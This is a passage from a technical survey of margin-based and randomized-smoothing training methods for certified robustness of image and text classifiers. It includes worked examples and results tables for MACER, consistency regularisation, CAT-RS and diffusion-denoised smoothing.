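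The geometric margin is the smallest tolerance over all rivals, which is the distance from z to the nearest decision boundary. The logit margin is the lead over the second-highest score, so the two margins can depend on different rivals. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 3 with a weight difference of norm 2, and leads "ship" by 4 with a weight difference of norm 5. The logit margin is 3, the lead over "dog". The geometric margin is 4/5 = 0.8, because the boundary with "ship" is closer than the boundary with "dog", which is at distance 3/2 = 1.5. A loss that increases the lead over "dog" may therefore not increase the geometric margin.

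For a smoothed classifier, every noisy copy whose representation moves by less than the geometric margin is a vote for the correct label. If 99% of copies move by less than that, the noise probability is at least 0.99, and at σ = 0.5 the certified radius is at least 1.16. The true radius may be much larger, because movement parallel to a boundary brings the representation no closer to it. In 128 dimensions, a move in a random direction typically has only about 9% of its length (1/√128) perpendicular to any given boundary, so a move of length 5 would change the distance to the boundary by about 0.44. Real noise does not move representations in uniformly random directions, so this is only a rough guide to how conservative the tolerance is.

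### Large margins in hidden layers

Support vector machines put a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to the hidden layers of deep networks, and later margin losses build on their work.

The distance to the boundary is hard to measure at a hidden layer because the layers between it and the scores are usually nonlinear, so the boundary is curved and the distance has no simple formula. A first-order approximation divides the score gap by the length of the gap's gradient with respect to the hidden layer's output. At the layer just before a linear head, this gradient is w_y − w_j, and the approximation equals the exact tolerance derived above.

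### Compact classes with distant boundaries

*Large Margin Discriminative Loss for Classification* (Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues, 2024) works at this last hidden layer, where the distance to the decision boundary is exact. A later revision, retitled *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, combines a margin loss with training on noisy images.

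Their starting point is that cross-entropy does not make the representations of a class compact. Their CIFAR-10 network has a 128-dimensional representation and ten classes, so a representation can move in at least 119 independent directions without changing any class probability. Cross-entropy does not limit how widely a class spreads along these directions.

One training step works as follows:

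1. Run the clean images and their noisy copies through the network. Average the clean representations of each class c to get its centroid m_c.
2. For compactness, penalise each clean representation z of class c by max(0, ‖z − m_c‖ − δ_v)². The penalty is zero inside a ball of radius δ_v around the centroid.
3. For the margin, compute each centroid's tolerance t against every rival class, counting t as negative if the centroid is on the wrong side of that boundary. Take the smallest and penalise the class by max(0, δ_d − t).
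4. For noise, apply the compactness penalty to the noisy copies too, with the same clean centroids as targets.
5. Add these terms, each with a weight, to the cross-entropy on the clean images.

The CIFAR-10 experiments use δ_v = 0.5 and δ_d = 5. A representation at distance 2 from its centroid has a compactness penalty of 1.5² = 2.25, and one at distance 0.4 has none. A centroid at distance 3.2 from the nearest decision boundary has a margin penalty of 1.8, and one that is 1 unit past the boundary has a margin penalty of 6.

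When the compactness and margin penalties are both zero on the training set, every training representation has a geometric margin of at least δ_d − δ_v, or 4.5 with these settings. This is because each representation is at most 0.5 from its class centroid, and the centroid is at least 5 from any of its boundaries. Representations of the same class are therefore at most 1 apart, and those of different classes are at least 9 apart.

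Several design choices concern computation and stability. Measuring the margin at centroids instead of at every image requires at most 90 distances per batch on CIFAR-10 (ten classes with nine rivals each), compared with 576 for a batch of 64 images. The margin is measured to the nearest rival instead of averaged over all rivals, so training cannot reduce the loss by improving only the class pairs that are already easy to separate. The margin penalty is not squared, so its gradient stays at full strength until the centroid is far enough from the boundary. The compactness penalty is squared, so it weakens near the edge of the ball and allows for a few unusual images.

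Centroids fluctuate between batches because a batch of 64 has only about six images per class. For the compactness term, Nguyen and colleagues smooth the centroids with a running average that gives the old centroid a weight such as 0.9. In the margin term, that weight would reduce the gradient to a tenth of its size, so they compute the centroids from the current batch alone. An optional term penalises the length of the centroids, because nothing else stops the margin loss from pushing them very far from the origin.

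### Aligning noisy inputs with their class

Stability training pulls a noisy copy towards its original, whereas the alignment term of Nguyen and colleagues pulls it towards the centroid of its class, and only until it is within δ_v of that centroid.

Suppose the decision boundary is 5 from the centroid. If a clean representation is 0.4 to the left of the centroid and its noisy copy is 0.4 to the right, a pairwise distance penalty pushes them together because they are 0.8 apart, although both are about 5 from the boundary and the difference cannot affect the label. The alignment penalty is zero. If the clean representation is instead 6 from the centroid, past the boundary, and its noisy copy is at 6.1, both have the wrong label. The pairwise penalty is small because they are only 0.1 apart, while the alignment penalty is 5.6² ≈ 31.

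Nguyen and colleagues argue that class-level alignment is less restrictive and therefore leaves the network freer to represent clean images well. This is true for pairs inside the ball, but the method is stricter in that it pulls every image of a class into the same small region. This reduces differences between, say, two breeds of dog, which a pairwise penalty does not affect. Unlike the pairwise distance, it also requires a label for each image.

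### Accuracy with and without noise

The experiments used CIFAR-10, SVHN and a set of 1,897 road photographs that Nguyen and colleagues collected and labelled as dry, wet or icy. The training noise had a standard deviation of 0.06 on CIFAR-10, 0.15 on SVHN and 0.157 on the road images. The table lists accuracy in per cent, first on clean images and then under the strongest test noise, which was close to the training noise on each dataset.

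| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noisy | SVHN, clean | SVHN, noisy | Road, clean | Road, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 92.73 | 64.93 | 95.69 | 66.36 | 96.84 | 59.34 |
| Gaussian training | 89.64 | 89.81 | 93.42 | 91.64 | 91.58 | 94.95 |
| Clean and noisy images | 91.48 | 90.06 | 95.34 | 91.62 | 96.31 | 95.39 |
| Stability training | 91.13 | 89.12 | 96.01 | 91.45 | 96.05 | 92.92 |
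| Full margin method | 92.67 | 91.15 | 96.13 | 92.47 | 97.37 | 95.52 |

Gaussian training lowered base accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points. The margin method avoided this loss and had the highest accuracy under noise. Its accuracy under noise was 26 to 36 points higher than that of a network trained without noise, but its lead over the best alternative trained with noise was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.8 on SVHN and 0.1 on the road images.

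Some of the differences are too small to mean much. The road test set has about 380 images, so the gain in base accuracy from 96.84% to 97.37% is only two more images classified correctly. On SVHN, the margin method's base accuracy is only 0.12 points above that of stability training. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the noise ten times for each trained network but do not report how much the results vary between training runs.

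The differences were larger for types of damage not seen in training. With 20 square patches masked in each road photograph, accuracy was 94.05% with the margin method, 89.89% after training on clean images and 80.99% after stability training. With both patches and Gaussian noise, the figures were 82.73%, 27.68% and 54.07%, in the same order. Stability training's resistance to noise and blur evidently did not extend to missing parts of the image. It was slightly ahead of the margin method on lower-resolution photographs, at 96.05% against 95.79%, a difference of one image.

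These results measure robustness to random noise, not certified robustness. Each prediction is a single run of the network, with no vote and no certificate, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test against adversarial attacks. The gains in accuracy on noisy inputs suggest higher probabilities of the correct class under noise, but they do not determine certified accuracy. The noise was also weak for smoothing, since the smallest σ Cohen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 was 0.12.

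The comparison covers only the complete method, so it cannot show whether the benefit came from the larger margins, the compact classes or the class-level alignment. Separating their effects would require training with each term removed in turn.

### Flatter loss surfaces

Nguyen and colleagues also give a theoretical link between stable representations and the shape of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input, and its eigenvalues λ_i measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Let η be the probability that Gaussian noise moves the representation by at most δ. If the logits never exceed K in size and a quadratic function describes the loss near the input, then

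Σ λ_i² ≤ (8/σ⁴)(η ω² δ² + 4(1 − η)K²),

where ω is the length of the head's longest weight vector. The proof bounds the change in loss by twice the largest change in any logit. That change is at most ωδ when the representation stays close and at most 2K otherwise. The bound is small when noise nearly always leaves the representation close to where it was, which is what the compactness and alignment terms encourage.

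The factor 8/σ⁴ is about 617,000 at σ = 0.06, so the theorem supports the direction of the effect more than its size. The experiments support the same direction. Test images with lower curvature kept the correct label in more of their ten noisy trials, and the margin method reduced curvature more than ordinary training on clean and noisy images did. But low curvature at one point does not certify robustness, because the loss may rise steeply a little further away.

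### The rescaling loophole

The scale of a representation is arbitrary. Suppose the layer before the head multiplies every representation by a constant α > 0, and the head divides its weights by α. Each score becomes

(w_c/α) · (αz) + b_c = w_c · z + b_c,

exactly as before. Distances between representations have changed by a factor of α, but the network's behaviour has not changed at all. An ordinary layer can make this change by multiplying its own weights and constants by α, even if a ReLU (which replaces negative values by zero) follows it.

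The proof by Nguyen and colleagues uses a slightly different rescaling. They multiply the representation and the head's constants by α but leave the head's weights alone. Every logit then grows by a factor of α, which preserves their order and therefore the label. The two versions have different effects on the logit margin:

| Quantity | Dividing the head's weights by α | Keeping the head's weights (Nguyen and colleagues) |
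|---|---|---|
| Distance between representations | Multiplied by α | Multiplied by α |
| Geometric margin | Multiplied by α | Multiplied by α |
| Logit margin | Unchanged | Multiplied by α |
| Class probabilities | Unchanged | More confident if α > 1, less if α < 1 |
| Labels, votes and certified radius | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Rescaling the representations can therefore satisfy a compactness loss or a geometric margin loss, if only one of them is used, without improving the classifier. Suppose the representations of a class's images lie within 1 of their centroid, and the centroid is 2 from the nearest boundary. Halving the representations satisfies a loss that only requires a radius of 0.5, and multiplying them by 2.5 satisfies one that only requires the boundary to be at least 5 away, but neither rescaling changes any predicted label.

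Rescaling alone cannot satisfy both requirements. Together they require the boundary to be ten times as far from the centroid as the edge of the class is, but rescaling leaves this ratio at 2 for any value of α. The network therefore has to separate the classes better relative to their spread, which is the reason Nguyen and colleagues give for combining the two terms.

Closing the loophole does not guarantee higher accuracy on new images, because training enforces the ratio only on the training set. Nguyen and colleagues prove a bound on the share of new inputs that fall outside the ball for their class, but it is too loose to provide that guarantee. Part of the bound does not shrink as the training set grows, and the bound drops below 100% only when the balls are so large that at least one crosses a decision boundary.

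The loophole remains if a loss combines a raw distance penalty with a logit margin. Multiplying the features by α = 0.1 and dividing the head's weights by α reduces the distance between clean and noisy representations to a tenth, and its square to a hundredth, but leaves the logit margin and the cross-entropy unchanged. The total loss falls, but every noisy copy keeps the same label and no certified radius changes. Weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights, discourages such large head weights but does not rule out a smaller rescaling of the same kind.

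To avoid the problem, the loss can use the geometric margin in place of the logit margin, or measure distance between logits. It can also rescale every representation to length 1 before measuring distance, as Zheng and colleagues did for image ranking. The ratio of the average distance to the geometric margin is a useful check after training because neither kind of rescaling affects it. The check is equally relevant to text classifiers whose training loss pairs a raw distance with a logit margin.

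### Controlling the weight norms

A large geometric margin protects against changes in the representation, but it protects against changes in the input only if the network does not stretch small input changes into large representation changes. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and in a plain ReLU network the total stretch is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. If the product up to the last hidden layer is 10, a geometric margin of 1.5 means no input change shorter than 0.15 can alter the base classifier's label.

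Rescaling cannot improve the guaranteed distance, because it multiplies the margin and the product of the spectral norms by the same α. But the guarantee is usually very weak for deep networks. If ten layers each have a spectral norm of 2, the product is 1,024, which reduces the guaranteed distance to about 0.0015.

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, bring weight norms into the theory of smoothing. Their classifier adds Gaussian noise to the network's weights as well as to the input, with the same σ for both, and takes a vote over the results. They prove a generalisation bound, which limits the error on new data in terms of the error on training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

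error on new inputs ≤ training error at margin γ + O(√((Φ + ln(nm/δ))/(m − 1))).

Here n is the number of layers and m the number of training examples. The training error at margin γ is stricter than the ordinary error, because a vote counts as correct only if the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by more than γ. The quantity Φ grows with the spectral norms and the overall size of the weights.

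The proof chooses σ so that, at least half the time, the noise changes no logit by as much as γ/8. Training examples with a large enough margin then keep their labels despite the noise. Smaller spectral norms mean that the same noise changes the logits less, so the proof can allow a larger σ. This σ also appears in their certified radius,

R = σ√(−2 ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)),

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. The bound on the error holds for input changes up to this radius. Smaller spectral norms can therefore improve both the error bound and the radius, provided that the margins on the training data do not shrink as well.

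For the same σ and vote shares, this radius is smaller than the one from Cohen and colleagues. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it is about 0.51 instead of 0.64. Jin and colleagues say that their experimental results are not comparable with those of standard smoothed classifiers, because their vote includes noisy weights.

The theorem covers fully connected networks with two classes, while the experiments have ten or more classes and use convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In practice, the theorem motivates a training penalty. Calculating every layer's spectral norm throughout training would take a lot of computation, so Jin and colleagues use an upper bound that depends on the lengths of the rows in each layer's weight matrix and the angles between them. Two rows of length 1 give a spectral norm of about 1.41 if they are parallel and 1 if they are at right angles. Weight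 decay already limits the lengths, so the new penalty targets the angles.

The method measures these angles with the noise that training already uses. Without its nonlinear steps, the network is a single matrix W, the product of all its layers. When Gaussian noise passes through W, the correlation between two outputs equals the cosine of the angle between the corresponding rows. The penalty is the sum of the absolute correlations between all pairs of outputs, multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 and added to the loss of Gaussian training. With ten classes, the sum ranges from 10, when different outputs are uncorrelated, to 100, when all are perfectly correlated. Multiplying a layer by a positive constant cannot reduce the sum, because it does not change any angle.

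Jin and colleagues measured spectral norms in small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, because right angles between the rows of W do not ensure that every layer has a small spectral norm. Both the spectral norm of W and the product of the layers' spectral norms fell as the weight of the penalty rose from 0 to 0.5, although large penalty weights could harm training accuracy. Computing the penalty once per pass through the training data added little time, about 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on ImageNet.

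The penalty raised certified accuracy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. Jin and colleagues describe the increase in certified radius as modest and present the results as curves, without a table of values.

Part of the gain may come from how σ was chosen. Each network's σ was the largest value tried at which adding noise to the weights lowered training accuracy by no more than about 2% on MNIST or 5% on the other datasets. A network with smaller spectral norms tolerates more weight noise, so it can use a larger σ, and the certified radius is proportional to σ. The penalty could therefore increase the radius even if the vote shares stayed the same.

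## Training for the margin of the smoothed classifier

The certified radius depends on two probabilities under noise, p_A for the winning class and p_B for the runner-up. The logit margin on the original input and how far noise moves the representation both influence these probabilities but do not determine them. Two networks can match on both measures while one has four times the certified radius of the other.

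Suppose there are two classes and each representation has two coordinates, of which the first equals the correct class's lead over the other class. Networks A and B both turn an original image into the representation (2, 0), so both have a logit margin of 2. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 shifts the two coordinates independently, and each shift follows a normal distribution with mean 0:

| Network | Standard deviation, first coordinate | Standard deviation, second coordinate | Average squared distance moved | p_A | Certified radius |
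|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 17 | 0.977 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 17 | 0.691 | 0.25 |

Most of the movement in A is parallel to the decision boundary and therefore harmless, while most of the movement in B is directly towards or away from it.

The radius in this example is σμ/s, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logit margin over the noisy copies. A training loss can increase the radius by raising μ, lowering s, or both.

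Gaussian training scores each noisy copy separately, whereas several later methods pool or compare the copies of an image. Many of them replace the count of votes, which gives no usable gradient, with a soft vote, in which the share of class c is

q_c = the average softmax probability of class c over k noisy copies.

### ADRE

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, proposed a penalty on the strongest wrong class, called ADRE (adaptive radius enhancing). They link the radius to the gap between the two probabilities with the bound

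R ≥ φ(σ/2)(p_A − p_B),

where φ is the smallest slope of Φ⁻¹. This slope is about 2.51, so the radius is at least 1.25σ(p_A − p_B). With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the bound gives 0.50 and the actual radius is 0.64. The bound is much looser for large radii, because the gap cannot exceed 1. At p_A = 0.999 and p_B = 0.001 it gives 0.63, while the actual radius is 1.55.

For each training image, ADRE draws k noisy copies, computes the soft vote, finds the wrong class j with the largest share, and minimises

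(average cross-entropy on the noisy copies) + λ log q_j.

Lowering q_j enlarges the radius when the soft vote is correct, since j is then the runner-up, and helps to correct the mistake when the vote is wrong and j is the winner. Because of the logarithm, reducing q_j from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss as much as reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01, so the loss still penalises classes that are already unlikely.

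Feng and colleagues also tried a more obvious objective, which rewards the gap Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) directly with a weight λ′. Training was unstable and could converge to poor solutions, especially with a large weight. They attribute this to the fact that the reward does not depend on the correct label, so a confidently wrong classifier can have a low loss. For example, with two classes, λ′ = 2, and a picture of a cat whose noisy copies all get the same probabilities, the loss is −0.10 when the probability of "cat" is 0.40 and −4.70 when it is 0.01. Gradient descent therefore makes the mistake more confident.

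On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, ADRE reached a smoothed accuracy of 67%, against 65% for Gaussian training. ADRE also raised certified accuracy from 41% to 48% at radius 0.5, from 23% to 30% at radius 1.0 and from 9% to 17% at radius 1.5. A larger λ generally raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers smoothed accuracy. At σ = 0.25, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered smoothed accuracy from 78% to 73% and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 34% to 37%. At σ = 0.5, however, the middle value of λ gave the lowest certified accuracy at large radii.

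The usual certificate can understate the benefit because it replaces p_B with 1 − p_A. If p_A = 0.9 and training has reduced p_B to 0.02, the full formula gives a radius of 0.83 at σ = 0.5 instead of 0.64. Feng and colleagues propose a procedure that bounds the two probabilities separately. It increased certified accuracy, most of all at high noise levels. The training results above use the standard CERTIFY procedure, so they do not depend on this change.

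### MACER

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, also train on an estimate of the radius, but only for images that the soft vote classifies correctly. They divide certified error at a chosen radius into two parts: images with the wrong label, and images with the right label but too small a radius. Cross-entropy addresses the first part and a hinge loss addresses the second. The total is

−log q_y + (λσ/2) max(γ − ξ, 0) × [1 if the soft vote is correct, otherwise 0],

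where ξ = Φ⁻¹(q_y) − Φ⁻¹(q_j) and j is the runner-up. The estimated radius is σξ/2.

With σ = 0.5, λ = 4 and soft shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimated radius is 0.64 and ξ is 2.56. Zhai and colleagues set γ = 8, so the hinge adds 5.44 to a cross-entropy of 0.11. The hinge falls to zero at an estimated radius of 4σ, slightly above the 3.8σ that CERTIFY can report with 100,000 samples, so it still penalises images whose radius is already close to the largest that can be certified.

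The cap is meant to keep training numerically stable. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is about 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, 37 at 0.99 and 2,500 at 0.9999, so an uncapped reward for the radius can produce extremely large gradients.

The soft vote can also underestimate the real vote. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and the other class 0.4 on every noisy copy, all the votes are correct, but the soft estimate of the radius is only 0.13 at σ = 0.5. Zhai and colleagues reduce this error by multiplying the logits by 16 before the softmax. In the example, this raises the probability to 0.998 and the estimated radius to about 1.48. They found that applying this factor only to the hinge term kept training stable.

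Increasing λ lowers smoothed accuracy and raises certified accuracy at large radii. Increasing γ has a similar but weaker effect.

MACER avoids adversarial search but needs many noisy copies of each image. With 16 copies per image on CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data took 504 seconds, compared with 31 for Gaussian training and 1,990 for SmoothAdv, which trains on adversarial examples for the soft vote. On ImageNet, MACER used two copies per image, and the full training run took 118 hours, compared with 54 for Gaussian training and 193 for SmoothAdv.

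*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) applies the same hinge to a network that acts on a single prediction instead of a vote, so the certificate does not cover the deployed network. Four simulated robots share the network, which steers them across a small grid while attacks alter each robot's local view. Fine-tuning with the hinge raised the success rate under the worst of 21 attack settings from 59.2% to 77.5%, but the average over all the settings rose by only 2.4 points. Success without an attack fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.0%. When Ahmed instead applied the hinge in a separate distillation step after training, success without an attack collapsed.

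### Consistency regularisation

Jeong and Shin avoid estimating the radius. If a network gives the same output for every noisy copy of an image, then p_A = 1 and the radius is as large as the certificate allows. Their loss therefore adds a penalty on disagreement to Gaussian training:

average over the noisy copies of L(F(x + δᵢ), y) + λL(F(x + δᵢ), F̄),

where F gives the class probabilities, F̄ is their mean over the copies, and L is the cross-entropy.

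Like any cross-entropy, this penalty is the sum of a KL divergence and an entropy. The KL term measures disagreement between the predictions for noisy copies of an image, and the entropy is that of their mean prediction. If two noisy copies of a cat image get "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the KL term is 0.12 and the entropy is 0.61, for a total penalty of 0.73.

The entropy term helped. Penalising only the KL divergence, or the squared difference between two predictions, also improved certified robustness on MNIST, but less than the full penalty. With a large λ, these alternatives often made the predicted class probabilities too nearly equal.

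The consistency penalty does not use the correct label, so it has the same weakness as the direct reward for the radius that Feng and colleagues rejected. Jeong and Shin found training stable over a wide range of λ, but the weakness appeared in their MNIST experiments, where a large enough λ, such as 40, often produced a classifier that gave every image the maximum certified radius and was no more accurate than guessing.

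Within the useful range, increasing λ lowers accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, raising λ from 10 to 20 lowered smoothed accuracy from 64.8% to 59.0% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.9% to 48.7%. At radius 1.5, certified accuracy rose from 22.8% to 27.0%. Training took 8.7 hours, compared with 4.6 for Gaussian training, 14.1 for MACER and 23.1 for SmoothAdv on the same type of graphics card.

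The networks also differed in how they produced stable votes. Jeong and Shin plotted the logit margin, which equals the gap between the log-probabilities of the correct class and its strongest rival, for noisy copies of an MNIST image. Consistency regularisation gave smaller but steadier margins, while MACER's margins spread over much larger values. In the ratio μ/s, consistency regularisation mainly reduces s, whereas MACER raises μ but s grows too.

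### Confidence-aware training

The same demand on every image can be wasteful or harmful. Some noisy copies really do look more like another class, and a network can label them correctly only by memorising the noise. For an easy image, ordinary sampling rarely finds the few noisy copies that cause errors. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, treat these cases differently in a method called CAT-RS:

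1. Draw M noisy copies of the image, usually four, and find the share p̂ that the network labels correctly.
2. Draw a number K from the binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p̂, and replace it with 1 if it is zero.
3. Add up the K smallest cross-entropy losses and divide by M. The hardest copies have no effect on this term unless K = M.
4. If K = M, search close to each noisy copy for a more damaging one. Add λ times the largest KL divergence found between a prediction and a target distribution.

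An image always gets the adversarial term if the network classifies all four of its noisy copies correctly. It gets the term 32% of the time with three correct and 6% with two. The target distribution in the last step is the smoothed prediction of another network already trained with Gaussian noise. After the search, Jeong and colleagues restore the noise's original mean and standard deviation so that it still resembles Gaussian noise.

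Because λ acts mainly on images that are already robust, a larger λ raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers smoothed accuracy. Increasing the number of noisy copies has the same effect. The adversarial search makes training about as slow as SmoothAdv.

### Results against Gaussian training

Jeong and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 and generally chose the hyperparameters that gave each one its best average certified radius. The radius 0 column gives smoothed accuracy and the other columns give certified accuracy, both in per cent.

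| σ | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 76.6 | 42.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 79.5 | 55.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Consistency | 75.8 | 58.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 76.3 | 58.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Gaussian | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | MACER | 64.2 | 49.9 | 34.8 | 20.2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Consistency | 64.3 | 50.6 | 36.2 | 22.8 | 0 |
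| 0.50 | CAT-RS | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Gaussian | 47.1 | 33.8 | 22.1 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| 1.00 | MACER | 41.4 | 35.2 | 29.3 | 23.4 | 17.4 |
| 1.00 | Consistency | 46.3 | 38.1 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 16.6 |
| 1.00 | CAT-RS | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 |

At σ = 0.5, these losses raise certified accuracy by 7 to 8 points at radius 0.5 and by 12 to 19 points at radius 1.5, but lower smoothed accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points. Only MACER at σ = 0.25 improves smoothed accuracy. The usual drop is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding, in their study of the average certified radius, that such methods lower p_A on hard inputs.

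MACER's scores are lower here than in its own paper, where Zhai and colleagues reported a smoothed accuracy of 66% at σ = 0.5 and a certified accuracy of 38% at radius 1.0. Jeong and Shin traced the difference to the test images, since they used the whole test set and Zhai and colleagues used 500 consecutive images.

For ImageNet at σ = 1.0, the four papers give these percentages:

| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
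|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 44 | 33 | 19 | 12 |
| ADRE, λ = 0.05 | 48 | 36 | 23 | 14 |
| MACER | 48 | 36 | 25 | 14 |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 41 | 34 | 25 | 18 |
| CAT-RS | 44 | 35 | 27 | 20 |

ADRE and MACER raise smoothed accuracy, while consistency regularisation and CAT-RS have the larger gains at radius 3.0. This comparison is rough because the consistency and CAT-RS figures come from 500 images, so their standard errors are around two points, and because training ranged from 50 epochs for ADRE to 120 for MACER.

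### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, at least for small radii. Researchers have moved towards large pretrained classifiers, using a diffusion model to remove the noise first, as in Carlini and colleagues' system. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested that system in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* with a classifier that had no further training for smoothing. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, its smoothed accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 64% for MACER, and its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 52.4%, compared with 43%.

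The classifier may still need training, because the denoiser makes mistakes. If it estimates the noise as ε̂ when the true noise is ε (both scaled to standard deviation 1), the denoised image is

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The classifier therefore receives a slightly wrong image, and the average error grows with σ. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that leaves a denoised image on which the classifier has a high loss, then train the classifier on that image. They report the best certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

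Dual Randomized Smoothing gives each image its own σ to soften the trade-off between accuracy and radius that a single noise level imposes. It uses one smoothed network to choose σ and a second to classify the image at that noise level. The chosen σ provably stays the same within a radius R_σ, and the classification at that σ has a certified radius R_c. The final certified radius is min(R_σ, R_c), because neither the noise level nor the label can change within that distance. Each stage may fail with probability at most α/2, so the total failure probability is at most α.

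Sun and colleagues train the first network on soft labels, which they make by estimating each training image's certified radius at every permitted noise level and applying a softmax to the radii. Radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 give the middle level a weight of 0.71, while radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give it only 0.36, because a wrong choice would reduce the radius only slightly. They also add consistency regularisation to enlarge R_σ. This regularisation made the choice of noise level less accurate, but R_σ then limited the final certificate for fewer images. Certified accuracy fell slightly at small radii and rose at large ones.

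The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent. It includes Multiscale, an earlier method that also adapts σ to each image, and CAT-RS from the earlier comparison.

| System | σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser | 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 0.50 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0 |
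| Diffusion denoiser | 1.00 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 4.89 |
| Multiscale | Varies | 76.51 | 39.15 | 28.46 | 15.95 | 5.31 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing, fine-tuned | Varies | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 6.65 |
| CAT-RS | 0.50 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 44.6 | 32.7 | 0 |

Dual Randomized Smoothing beats Multiscale at every radius shown except 0. Its advantage over a fixed noise level is that it can certify a wider range of radii. The denoiser with σ fixed at 0.5 does better at every radius shown up to 1.25 but cannot certify radius 2.0. The pattern is the same on ImageNet. At radius 1.0, the fine-tuned dual system reaches 48.0% accuracy and the system with σ fixed at 0.5 reaches 52.4%, but at radius 2.0 the dual system reaches 17.0% and the fixed system 0%. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds with the dual system and 14.1 with standard smoothing.

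CAT-RS remains well ahead of the denoiser on CIFAR-10 at larger radii, despite its much lower smoothed accuracy. Its certificates used 100,000 samples instead of 10,000, but this probably explains only a small part of the 13-point gap at radius 1.25. Training for the vote therefore still seems useful at large radii. Sun and colleagues also assigned each image to one of several existing networks. For σ = 1.0, their strongest choice was a network from their earlier study, which used a modified form of Gaussian training, rather than the denoiser.

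### Agreement between outputs and agreement between features

Consistency regularisation and a distance penalty on representations both reward stability under noise, but consistency regularisation, like a penalty on the logits, ignores changes in the representation that leave the outputs the same. It also puts little weight on most movement far from a decision boundary, so it concentrates on the changes that affect votes. With two classes, increasing the correct class's logit lead from 6 to 12 raises its probability by less than 0.003, while reducing the lead from 1 to −1 lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27.

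A distance penalty on features would assign the same average squared distance, 17, to networks A and B from the start of this discussion, and would penalise A's harmless second coordinate most heavily. A consistency penalty would ignore that coordinate and reduce the harmful variation in B. A network also cannot lower the consistency penalty by shrinking its features and enlarging the head's weights to compensate, because the outputs do not change.

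Feature agreement has an advantage over output agreement if someone later replaces the head. The new head may use feature directions that the old one did not, and training for output agreement does not stabilise those directions. Feature agreement can also be used before any head exists.

The target that predictions are trained to agree with also matters. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Jeong and colleagues at σ = 0.5, stability training, which uses the prediction on the original image as its target, had a smoothed accuracy of 62.1% and a certified accuracy of 23.8% at radius 1.0. Consistency regularisation had 64.3% and 36.2%, respectively.

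ADRE, MACER, consistency regularisation and CAT-RS train only on noisy copies and do not require a correct prediction on the original image. A network trained with these losses could therefore gain certified accuracy while its base accuracy falls, which would matter to anyone who also runs the base classifier without a vote. The published tables would not show this fall, because the main comparisons report smoothed accuracy instead of base accuracy.

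## A loss that combines feature distance and margin for text classifiers

A perturbed input keeps its label when its representation moves less than the distance to the nearest decision boundary. UniT, a 2023 framework for training text classifiers, has a penalty that weighs two related quantities against each other: how far a perturbation moves the representation and how large the logit margin is. The UniT experiments also test the distance and margin terms separately, so they give the most direct evidence on whether combining the terms helps.

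UniT builds on two earlier certification methods for text, SAFER and CISS. SAFER's first author is Mao Ye, and UniT's is Muchao Ye.

### Synonym substitution

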